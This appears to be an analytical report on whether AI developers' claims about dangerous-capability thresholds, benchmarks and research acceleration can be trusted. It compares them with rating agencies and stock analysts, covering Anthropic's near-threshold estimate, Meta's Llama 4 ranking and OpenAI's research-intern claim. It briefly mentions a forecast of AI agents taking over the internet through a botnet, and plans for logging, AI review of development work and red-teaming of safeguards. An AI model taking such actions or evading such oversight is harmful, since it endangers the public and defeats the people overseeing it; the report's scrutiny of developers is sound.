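By August, Anthropic was assessing much more capable models against a threshold that did cover acceleration. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect its AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's automation of research is the reason, rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

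The evidence of acceleration was substantial. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. But Claude's overall effect was hard to judge. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company kept its rating for this risk at "low", though with less conviction than before, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

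In its public report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

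METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is 1.5% below the threshold of 2, a difference too small for anyone to measure reliably. If a reader's best estimate is 1.97 and the uncertainty is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is 46%. The standard deviation is invented, but any realistic value gives a similar answer. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower the chance. With a best estimate of 1.8, the chance is about 25%, which is still high enough to tell readers about.

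METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement of "less than two" was consistent with its central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how easily it could be wrong. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed the public better.

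Anthropic's threshold was meant as a warning, so crossing it would not have shown that the danger had arrived. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, the company said a doubling "functions as a potential early warning", while the scenario it feared most was a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold increase in effective computing power within a year. This explains why METR could accept the low risk rating and still question the threshold decision. It also makes the failure to state the uncertainty harder to excuse, because an early warning is most useful before anyone can be sure of it.

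Anthropic had also said it planned to complete several demanding measures by the time its models crossed the threshold. These included ambitious security research, logging and AI review of all critical development work, and an internal team better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outside participants in its reward programmes. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was not close to finishing all of them. If so, the company had a reason to prefer an answer below two, though the documents don't show that this influenced anyone.

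Anthropic defines the threshold in its own policy and can rewrite the definition. Mowshowitz wrote that the August report replaced some simple definitions with more detailed ones. He thought the new wording on automated research was acceptable but worried that the definition for novel biological weapons had become too narrow. He expects developers to change or sidestep a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even when it technically hasn't. The rating agency could likewise adjust its model or relax its standard.

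In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The filing sounds closer to the private August version of the risk report than to the public one. But almost three months had passed, and the company may simply have sped up. Cotra thinks it had already crossed the threshold when it filed. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation she relied on and had not seen its unredacted findings.

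Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, responded to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much the company had sped up. Brinsa reports that McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. This uncertainty reasonably excuses Anthropic's difficulty in choosing a number, but it does less to justify a public statement that placed the number on one side of the threshold.

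Anthropic had much less room for judgement on another question, whether AI could fully replace its research staff. It tested how many real, already solved research problems a model could diagnose, leaving out those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, handled reliably. Its unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, and the company thought a model able to replace the staff would score about 85%. Anthropic chose both the test and the 85% mark, so its judgement still matters, but the way someone rounded an estimate could hardly explain a gap of 22 points.

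### Choosing which result to publish

A developer can also run several tests and publish only the best result. As with ratings shopping, this selection creates bias even if nobody changes a score.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. The study found that a few large developers could test many private variants before choosing one to release. It counted 27 from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release. The researchers also submitted identical copies of one model, and the copies received different ratings, which showed that chance affected the results.

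If a developer picks the highest-rated of 27 equally good variants, and each rating contains a random error with a standard deviation *σ*, the winning rating will on average be about 2*σ* too high. If *σ* is 8 points, the winner appears about 16 points better than it is. A competitor that submits one equally good model gets no such benefit.

LMArena, the organisation that ran the ranking, disputed the study. It said that private testing was open to all developers, and that it published ratings only for models that developers had released, not the highest score from a private trial. It also objected to the researchers' simulation of the effect, because variants can differ in quality and choosing a better one is a legitimate use of testing. These points are reasonable, and if LMArena rates the chosen model on fresh votes, most of the gain from luck should disappear. But a developer with more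 attempts can still learn more than its competitors about what voters like, and a model tuned to win votes may be no better at anything else.

Meta had already provided an example in April 2025, when it advertised a high ranking for an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The version it released for download was different and later ranked much lower. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected of developers, and changed its rules. Singh and several of her co-authors worked at or with Cohere, which competes with Meta, so the critics had a stake as well. But counting private variants, as they did, requires much less judgement than estimating how far the practice distorted the ranking.

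A developer that wants to stay below a threshold for dangerous abilities would gain by publishing its lowest test result. It might get a low result by testing an early version of a model, or by giving the model less time and fewer tools. METR did not accuse Anthropic of this in its review of the February report. But readers need to know how many versions and set-ups a developer tried before they can treat a single low score as reassuring.

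### When developers err towards caution

Some threshold decisions have gone against the developer. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company treated it as having reached the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Two months earlier, Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model required them.

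These decisions are evidence that developers don't always resolve doubt in their own favour. They are weaker evidence that interests have no effect, because both companies had the safeguards ready and released the models anyway. A high rating can also advertise a model's abilities, as the previous section explained. By contrast, some of the measures linked to the threshold were apparently unfinished when Anthropic made its August decision. Developers may therefore be most tempted to judge that a model is below a threshold when they are least prepared to put the required safeguards in place. A few decisions can't settle this, but outsiders could test it by recording which safeguards were ready each time a developer made a close call.

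Griffin and Tang had 916 adjustments, a formal model to compare them with, and several years of later downgrades. The evidence about AI developers' threshold decisions is a few cases, mostly from one company, and there is no agreed model of how fast Anthropic's research would have gone without AI. The figure of 1.97 came from one of several indicators, and an outsider who singled out the indicator closest to two would be selecting evidence too. The CDO study gives readers good reason to ask about close calls, but they cannot use its 12-point average adjustment to correct a developer's estimate.

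Most of the AI cases concern Anthropic, partly because it published long reports and gave METR material that contradicted the impression some of those reports left. Mowshowitz said he had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but had not expected the company to disclose them all. A developer that reported only "below threshold" would give critics no survey to criticise and no private estimate to compare with the public one, so counting known faults would make the most secretive company look the most reliable.

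## When reputation keeps a repeated claimant honest

A developer that misleads readers about one model will still want them to believe its claims about the next. Rating agencies defended themselves with a similar argument after the subprime crisis, saying that deliberately lax ratings would have put their reputations at too much risk. Whether that defence holds depends on how the immediate gain from a false claim compares with the likely later loss.

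### What a false claim earns and costs

Suppose that shading a claim, or tilting it in one's own favour, gains a developer *g* today. With probability *p*, somebody exposes it after *T* periods and the developer loses reputation worth *V*. Future losses matter less than present ones, so each period of waiting multiplies the loss by a discount factor *δ*, a number slightly below 1. Honesty pays when

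*g* < *p* × *δ*ᵀ × *V*

In an invented example, *V* is 100 and *δ* is 0.95 a quarter. If outsiders have a 90% chance of exposing a claim next quarter, the expected loss from shading it is 0.9 × 0.95 × 100 = 85.5. If they have only a 10% chance, and would need 20 quarters, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.95²⁰ × 100, or about 3.6. A developer that could gain 20 from shading either claim would shade only the second. Most of the difference comes from the lower chance of exposure, which divides the expected loss by 9, while the longer delay divides it by less than 3.

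This reasoning applies only to developers that deliberately slant their claims. A developer that sincerely overrates its safeguards doesn't think it has anything to hide, although fear of embarrassment may make it check its work more carefully.

### Why reputation can fail at rating agencies

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which half of all investments are good and never default, while the other half are bad and sometimes do. A rating agency has a private signal about which kind it is rating, and the signal is right more often than not. The investment's seller pays only for a rating it chooses to publish, so an unfavourable rating earns the agency nothing. Some investors take ratings at face value, while the rest understand the agency's incentives but can't see its signal.

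If an investment with an inflated rating defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on. If the investment survives, nobody finds out. An agency with a bad signal therefore inflates the rating when

fee > *a* × *d* × *V*

where *a* is the chance that its signal is right, *d* is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and *V* is again the value of its reputation. Suppose that *a* is 90%, *V* is 100 and bad investments default 30% of the time. Lying then has an expected cost of 27. In a boom that lowers the default rate to 10%, the expected cost is 9, so an agency that could charge a fee of 15 would be honest in the ordinary year and lie in the boom. Bolton and colleagues also expected more investors to take ratings on trust in good times, which raises the fee an agency can charge for an inflated one.

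The model probably makes reputation look stronger than it is. Its investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, an assumption that Bolton and colleagues called "somewhat extreme". Real investors often can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) modeled a rating agency whose reputation changes over time. Investors don't know whether the agency is committed to the truth or would lie for profit. The agency earns a fee on a complex product only if it gives a high rating, and a better reputation brings a higher fee. They found that reputation keeps the agency honest only when a large enough share of its income comes from business other than rating complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough it inflates every rating.

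A good reputation can make lying more attractive because it lets a rating agency charge more for a favourable rating. Investors may also lose less trust in a reputable agency when a bond it rated highly defaults. If top-rated bonds default 1% of the time under an honest agency and 5% under a lax one, investors who are 95% sure that an agency is honest will still be 79% sure after one default, while investors who started at 50% will fall to 17%.

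Some evidence supports the link with income. Mathis and colleagues found that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage bonds rated AAA rose over the eight years before they wrote. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. Between 2000 and 2008, the agency's largest source of revenue was structured finance, which includes CDOs, and these products defaulted unusually often for their ratings. But they were also new and hard to rate, so money may not have been the only reason.

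Economists disagree about how much the payment arrangement matters. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley develop a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though sellers can hide the ones they dislike. They blame regulators' reliance on ratings more than the payment arrangement. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro argue in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* that the value of an agency's reputation changes with its fees, default rates and competition for analysts. An agency that was honest for years may therefore have good reason to stop being honest.

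### Analysts with a name to lose

Studies of stock analysts can separate a person's reputation from an employer's. Fang and Yasuda (2005), in *Analyst Reputation, Conflict of Interest, and Forecast Accuracy*, examined American earnings forecasts from 1983 to 2002. They counted analysts as stars if money managers had voted them into an annual magazine ranking, and classed ten large underwriters as top banks. Stars' forecast errors were about 4.4% smaller than other analysts', after adjusting for differences between the companies they covered.

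To check whether stars were simply better at the job, Fang and Yasuda looked at booms in new share listings, when banks had the most underwriting fees to win. During booms, non-stars at the top banks became less accurate relative to non-stars elsewhere, but stars at the top banks did not, and their advantage over their non-star colleagues grew. Inexperienced recruits don't explain the decline. About 80% of the non-stars at these banks had been in the same group the year before, both in booms and at other times, and newcomers were more accurate than those who had stayed.

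The timing helps address a problem in the earlier studies of affiliated analysts: companies may have chosen underwriters whose analysts already liked them. If that were the whole explanation, the gap in accuracy should be similar every year. Honest enthusiasm does not easily explain why accuracy suffered mainly when fees were highest, and only among analysts without a personal reputation to protect.

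Fang and Yasuda (2009), in *The Effectiveness of Reputation as a Disciplinary Mechanism in Sell-Side Research*, concluded that analysts' personal reputation restrains conflicts of interest but that a bank's reputation alone does not. This is probably because analysts can take their personal reputation to another employer, while they share the bank's reputation with hundreds of colleagues.

Skill still accounts for some of the stars' advantage. Fang and Yasuda (2014), in *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?*, found that stars' recommendations did better than other analysts' even before they were elected stars. A personal reputation also doesn't guarantee honesty. Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch and Jack Grubman of Salomon Smith Barney had both been stars, and after the dot-com boom both paid multi-million-dollar fines and were banned from the industry for life.

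Powerful readers can also restrain an analyst. *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research* (Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues, 2005) examined recommendations on 6,337 American companies from 1994 to 2000. Analysts were more optimistic about their banks' clients, but the same analyst tended to be more cautious about companies owned mostly by institutional investors. These investors vote in the magazine poll and decide which brokers receive their trading commissions, so they can punish an analyst who misleads them.

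The effect was substantial. Analysts had a 24% chance of rating a stock more favourably than the consensus, and that chance was six percentage points higher when institutional ownership was one standard deviation lower. In one version of the analysis, holdings by the 100 largest institutions had more than twice the effect of smaller institutions' holdings, but in another the difference was not significant. Small investors presumably benefited too, because they could read the same, more cautious recommendations.

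Unlike Fang and Yasuda, Ljungqvist and colleagues found that a bank's reputation helped as well. Analysts were less aggressive if their bank had a large share of the underwriting market and loyal clients. But Ljungqvist and colleagues studied how favourable recommendations were, while Fang and Yasuda studied the size of forecast errors and ranked banks differently. It remains unclear how well a company's reputation restrains the people who work there.

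Reputation may also concentrate bias in the claims that matter most. *Reputation acquisition of underwriter analysts* (Wang, 2009) models a biased analyst who tells the truth about most stocks but sometimes gives the worst ones the highest rating. When she risks her reputation on a lie, she chooses the most profitable one. Wang's data fit this prediction. Recommendations from lead underwriters' analysts did worse than other analysts' only in the "strong buy" category, and the gap was larger for companies whose prospects were more uncertain. A developer's long record of accurate test scores is therefore limited evidence for the accuracy of a risk estimate on which much more depends.

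### Customers, rivals and staff

Repeat business gives AI developers more reason to be honest than it gives rating agencies. Bolton and colleagues found that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for sellers who bring it repeat business, because those sellers want high ratings. A developer's repeat customers, however, generally want the truth about the product they are paying for.

Those customers are valuable. In June 2026, PitchBook (2026) estimated that businesses supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 customers had contracts worth over $1 million a year. It also estimated that existing customers' spending was growing by at least 40% a year. Losing one of them would cost Anthropic a growing stream of income, so *V* is high for any claim that customers can check.

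Customers check whether AI saves them money. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that companies were becoming concerned about their AI spending. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% reported AI cost savings below 10%. A developer that exaggerates how useful its models are can't stop customers from measuring their own savings.

Customers can punish a developer only if they can leave. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes said that Anthropic had to maintain trust and accuracy so that people would keep using its products, and that it also had to become so integrated into customers' businesses that switching would be almost impossible. If it succeeds in that integration, it will risk losing less business when it disappoints customers.

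Most customers also have little reason to punish a false claim about catastrophic risk. METR said Anthropic's August report understated the company's acceleration, but that did not imply that customers' software worked less well. Institutional investors restrained analysts because they could judge the research, lost money when it was bad and controlled the commissions. No readers of risk reports have the same combination of ability to judge, incentive and power. Governments come closest to matching investors' power. The US government had blacklisted Anthropic twice by June, according to Fortune (2026). But officials would need to recognise a misleading risk estimate before they could penalise it.

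Rival developers have the expertise to find errors and a motive to publicise them. Researchers at Cohere, for example, helped count the private model variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena. But rivals can test only models they can use, and they have less reason to challenge claims that make the whole industry look good.

Frequent releases help keep a developer honest, because one that misleads customers about a model may need their trust again within months. But frequent releases can also make old errors seem irrelevant. By the time outsiders show that a developer overstated one model's safeguards, the developer may be selling the next model and promising better safeguards.

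Staff can see internal results that customers and rivals can't, and capable researchers can easily find other jobs. Smith (2025) reported that more than half the researchers credited on Meta's original Llama paper left the company within months of its publication. Researchers can therefore leave an employer they distrust, but someone who slants a claim may also have left by the time others discover it. Developers usually publish system cards and risk reports under the company's name, so most researchers who write them have less of a public track record to protect than a star analyst does.

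### Meta after Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 using the ranking of a different version of the model. Anyone could download the released model and discover the difference, so exposure was almost certain to come quickly, but that did not prevent the misleading claim.

In a podcast interview that Willison (2025) quoted on May 1, Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could come near the top of the ranking. He treated this as a reason to be careful with benchmarks, many of which he thought were easy to game.

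Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was blunter, telling the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit," according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun said Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. He also said many people had left and more would follow.

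If LeCun is right, the people responsible suffered a severe penalty, although it came from their own chief executive. But LeCun had worked little on Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be partly second-hand. He was also leaving to start a company based on a different approach, which gave him an interest in describing Meta's work as a failure.

The penalty for misleading people is also hard to separate from the penalty for a disappointing model. Small (2026) wrote in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'* that Zuckerberg sidelined the group after Llama 4 "flopped" and critics accused the team of fudging benchmarks. Smith reported that Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025, but a company may cut jobs for many reasons. Most of the original Llama authors left long before Llama 4's release, so their departures can't count as punishment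 for it.

Meta could afford to start again, and spent billions of dollars on a new AI laboratory, which released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reported that the model was competitive with leading systems in benchmark results that Meta had published. Only a year after Llama 4, the company's own test results were again part of the case for its latest model, though Kahn made clear that they came from Meta.

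Mathis and colleagues found that income from other business helps to keep a rating agency honest, but such income is a restraint only if a loss of trust would endanger it. Meta gets most of its revenue from advertisers, who had little reason to leave because of a chatbot ranking, so that revenue was a weak restraint. Anthropic depends far more on its models, so it could lose more if it were caught making a misleading claim about them, but it can also earn more from a flattering one.

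### A share listing and a race for the lead

A share listing raises the immediate reward for a flattering claim. Fortune reported in June that Anthropic was valued at nearly $1 trillion as it prepared for its listing. If small exaggerations let a company worth $1 trillion sell new shares equal to 5% of its value at a price 10% too high, it would receive about $5 billion too much, and the buyers would bear most of the loss once the truth came out.

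Fang and Yasuda's findings suggest that employees without personal reputations are most likely to give in to pressure during listing booms. Once a company has listed, however, it has to report to its shareholders every quarter and may want to sell more shares. The temptation to exaggerate should therefore be strongest just before a listing, in claims that nobody can check until well afterwards.

A race for a lasting lead weakens reputation in another way, because a developer that expects to win may not expect to need its readers' trust for long. If the invented example also includes a 10% chance each quarter that one developer gains a permanent lead, after which no developer's income depends on its past honesty, the effective discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The expected cost of shading a claim falls only from 85.5 to 77 when the shading is likely to be exposed next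 quarter, but from 3.6 to 0.4 when it might be exposed after 20 quarters.

These figures hold *V* at 100, but a reputation is worth less if it will bring in profits for a shorter time, so the true fall would be larger in both cases. Even then, a developer in a race would have good reason to be honest about how well its model writes code, because customers will soon find out, but almost no reputational incentive to be honest about a danger that might take five years to appear. An agreement to slow the race could strengthen that incentive if developers believed the agreement would last, since they would expect to need their readers' trust for longer.

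## What happens when outcomes arrive late or never

Stock analysts forecast the same companies over a quarter, a year and five years, and their forecasts are usually more optimistic when the outcome takes longer to arrive. But analysts without an obvious conflict of interest show much of the same optimism, and some claims stay inflated even though anyone could check them within a year.

### Forecast error by horizon

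*Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023) compared analysts' forecasts of earnings per share with what companies later reported, using data from 1986 to 2019. Each row is an average of more than a million monthly observations.

| Forecast horizon | Average forecast | Average outcome | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.319 | 0.291 | 10% |
| Two quarters | 0.376 | 0.323 | 16% |
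| Three quarters | 0.413 | 0.341 | 21% |
| One year | 1.320 | 1.167 | 13% |
| Two years | 1.771 | 1.387 | 28% |

The first three rows concern a single quarter's earnings and the last two a full year's, so the rise is clearest within each group.

Analysts also forecast how fast earnings will grow over about five years. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) found that from 1982 to 1998 the median forecast was about 14.5% a year, while median actual growth was about 9%. For the fifth of companies with the highest forecasts, analysts predicted 22.4% a year. Median growth in that group was 18.3% in the first year, but 11.5% a year over three years and 9.5% over five. The five-year figure is probably too high, because about 38% of these companies dropped out of the sample between the first year and the fifth.

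Analysts expected the companies with the highest growth forecasts to outgrow those with the lowest by 16.4 percentage points a year. The actual difference over five years was 7.5 points a year, and a simple rule based on dividends would have predicted 5.9. Chan and his co-authors concluded that analysts' forecasts added information only over shorter horizons.

Other studies also found that long-term forecasts were too optimistic. *The Accuracy of Analysts' Long-Term Earnings Per Share Growth Rate Forecasts* (Cusatis and Woolridge, 2008) found that one-year forecasts were too optimistic and long-term ones were worse. *Why Do Analysts Issue Long-Term Earnings Growth Forecasts* cites a 1999 study in which long-term forecasts exceeded actual growth by seven percentage points a year and were less accurate than assuming no change in earnings. But the error doesn't rise steadily with the forecast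 horizon across studies. Compounded over five years, Chan's medians imply forecasts about 28% too high, the same as the two-year error in the table.

### How much of the error comes from the conflict?

Dechow, Hutton and Sloan (2000), in *The Relation Between Analysts' Forecasts of Long-Term Earnings Growth and Stock Price*, collected 7,169 growth forecasts made around share offerings from 1981 to 1990. Banks can win fees from such offerings. On average, analysts predicted growth of 16.2% a year and the companies achieved 5.7%. At the predicted rate, a company earning $100 million would earn $212 million five years later, compared with $132 million at the actual rate.

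In their long-term forecasts, affiliated analysts overstated growth by 14.4 percentage points a year and unaffiliated analysts by 10.3. Earlier research had found no such gap in annual forecasts around offerings. Dechow and her co-authors suggested that this was because the magazine that ranked analysts considered the accuracy of their annual forecasts but not of their long-term ones. An analyst could therefore please a client with a high five-year forecast at little risk to their reputation.

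Affiliated analysts also forecast 6.5 points more growth for each extra 1% of the offering's value that their employer earned in fees as lead underwriter. But the fee explained less than 1% of the variation in their errors, so it is a poor guide to the error in any particular forecast.

The size of the affiliation effect is uncertain. On offerings that both groups covered, the forecast error was still 14.3 points for affiliated analysts and 10.5 for unaffiliated analysts. But Lin and McNichols matched forecasts one to one in a mostly later period and found that affiliated analysts' growth forecasts were only about half a point higher. In either comparison, the two groups shared most of the error. Some unaffiliated analysts may have been seeking future business from the same companies, and others may have been bad at forecasting five years ahead.

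A distant horizon can distort forecasts even without a conflict of interest. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) found that earnings forecasts made by computer programs, which earn no fees, had almost no bias at one year but overreacted strongly to information at two. This overreaction might help explain why the highest growth forecasts are the most exaggerated. It explains less well why analysts' forecasts are too high on average, because the machine forecasts built by van Binsbergen and colleagues had no significant average error at any horizon.

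### Price targets and the missing scorekeeper

Analysts' price targets suggest that quick, clear outcomes are not enough to keep forecasters honest. A price target is an estimate of what a share will cost, usually in 12 months, and anyone can then check it against the actual price. Palley, Steffen and Zhang (2019), in *Consensus Analyst Target Prices*, examined 465,797 monthly averages of analysts' targets from 1999 to 2018. The targets implied an average return of 21.7%, but the shares returned 9.3%.

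More recent figures look no better. *Are Sell Recommendations More Accurate?* covers American companies up to early 2025 and reports an average miss, in either direction, of 41 percentage points for "buy" recommendations and 32 for "sell". Market Index (2026) checked year-old targets for 217 Australian shares and found that 52.5% of the shares were more than 10% below their targets, while 28.1% were more than 10% above. One year in one market proves little, but these targets also tended to be too high.

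Analysts may face no consequences for inaccurate forecasts because the people who pay them don't check the results. Palley and colleagues quote a bank's research director who thought an analyst was good if clients paid for the work, whether or not the forecasts came true. Some analysts also leave old targets in place after bad news, a delay that the published version of the study, *The Effect of Dispersion on the Informativeness of Consensus Analyst Target Prices*, links to their incentives. An early outcome makes a false claim riskier for a forecaster only if someone with power over them checks the result.

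### How soon anyone can score a developer

Readers can check an AI developer's test score within days if they have access to the model and the test. The deadline for a dated milestone arrives within months, although the developer may decide what counts as reaching it. People may never agree on how accurate a claim about AI speeding up research was, because nobody can observe how fast the same researchers would have worked without it. An estimate of catastrophic risk may never have an outcome to be scored against.

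The evidence from analysts suggests that developers' claims become less reliable in roughly that order. Price targets suggest that it may also matter whether anyone the developer depends on will compare the claim with the result. Customers do this for claims about a new model's abilities, but few have a reason to check last year's claim about research speed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how hard research speed is to measure. The company's researchers were each running more experiments in August than at any time since it began tracking in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such counts because, as AI takes over some tasks, the ones it can't do take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

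### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI published that account on September 6, 2026, and announced in it that the company had met a target from the previous autumn. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman had said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). He also wrote that OpenAI might fail completely.

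A columnist at The Information was struck by the "very specific prediction" that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made at the same event. The prediction had a specific date but only a vague description of the intern. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes it as a system that would significantly accelerate human research. Neither description included a test that would settle whether OpenAI had succeeded. The company also had an audience to impress. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) notes that OpenAI made the announcement on the day it completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation.

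The target was clearer by March 2026. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous" intern that could do tasks that would take a person a few days. In September, OpenAI defined the intern as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled person several days. OpenAI therefore didn't invent the time span after seeing its results. Requiring human direction is reasonable because human interns work under direction too, but this definition is easier to meet than the word "autonomous" suggests.

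Much of the evidence concerned how heavily OpenAI's researchers used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent can also run for hours and produce nothing useful.

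OpenAI tried to measure success by having an AI system classify the results of researchers' requests, leaving out those with an uncertain outcome. It found that success rates had generally risen between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had required at least one human intervention. The text of the announcement gives no success rate for tasks lasting a few days, although its definition of an intern included them.

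In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported newer OpenAI figures, in which agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. These figures show how much the September claim depends on human direction, but they don't refute it, since an agent that fails alone may succeed with direction.

Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI had set its date in advance and try the coding agents it sells, but they couldn't inspect the research tasks, the records of human help or the classifier's decisions. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade.

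A company that forecasts its own earnings has some power over the result. Dechow and colleagues cite research showing that managers push up reported earnings around share offerings. Van Binsbergen and colleagues describe earlier research showing that analysts sometimes help by lowering their forecasts until the company can beat them. Feng and McVay (2010) found that analysts who wanted underwriting business for their banks relied too heavily on managers' short-term guidance. Their forecasts became less accurate, but on average their banks benefited by winning the business.

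Company managers can't redefine "earnings" after the quarter ends. Accounting rules define the term, auditors check the figure, and a sale that managers bring forward is missing from the next quarter. OpenAI had none of these constraints when it decided what counted as an intern. It could also raise its measures of agent use by letting researchers spend more on agents. Grading itself generously will hurt OpenAI only if readers hold it to its next target, the automated researcher it has promised by March 2028.

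To its credit, OpenAI published the unflattering figure on human intervention, called its measurements preliminary and said that people still chose the research priorities. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki also warned of new dangers from the acceleration and called for companies to slow down. On the evidence available, OpenAI met its own definition by its own measurements, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. If the intern had to be autonomous, OpenAI's success is doubtful.

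### Forecasts by laboratory leaders

Altman made another forecast that month, which outsiders can check more easily. On October 29, 2025, he wrote that OpenAI's systems might make small new discoveries in 2026 and possibly big ones in 2028, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI 30 GW AI compute plan*. By October 2026, OpenAI's models had proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics. The table lists these two forecasts with four others from OpenAI and Anthropic.

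| Forecast | Made | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: an intern-level research assistant | October 2025 | September 2026 | Hit by OpenAI's own definition |
| Altman: small discoveries by AI | October 2025 | 2026 | Hit |
| Altman: possibly big discoveries by AI | October 2025 | 2028 | Came about two years early |
| Anthropic: more capable models "in the coming months" | June 2026 | No date | Hit within 12 weeks |
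| Amodei: AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet | September 2026 | March to September 2027 | Open |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Open |

The absence of a clear miss is weak evidence that these forecasts are reliable. Altman called the intern plausible and the big discoveries possible, so he could easily have explained a failure. Amodei warned only that an attack could happen, so a year without one would not prove him wrong. Anthropic controls when its models come out, so it can influence whether its forecasts about them come true. Six forecasts from two companies are also far too few to calculate a meaningful hit rate, and the sample may be skewed because people tend to repeat the forecasts that came true.

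Other statements can't be scored because they don't give a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* quotes Altman as saying that "ten-person, billion-dollar companies" would appear "pretty soon". The forecast about discoveries is the most informative of the set because mathematicians outside OpenAI can check a proof, and because Altman erred by expecting too little.

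### Outsiders expected too little

Outsiders' forecasts are better recorded, because many people have answered the same precise questions in surveys. In one survey, AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, compared their median answers with what happened.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
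| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Although half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, they underestimated the results on two of the five tests and expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached. They were almost exactly right on two other tests and too optimistic about the fifth. An outdated starting figure in the survey caused part of the revenue error, but Epoch AI calculated that correcting it would not have closed the gap.

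According to Epoch AI's explanation of the Cybench error, many forecasters who gave their reasons thought developers would avoid reporting high scores, because evidence of hacking ability would bring them more scrutiny. Correcting for this conflict of interest made their forecasts less accurate.

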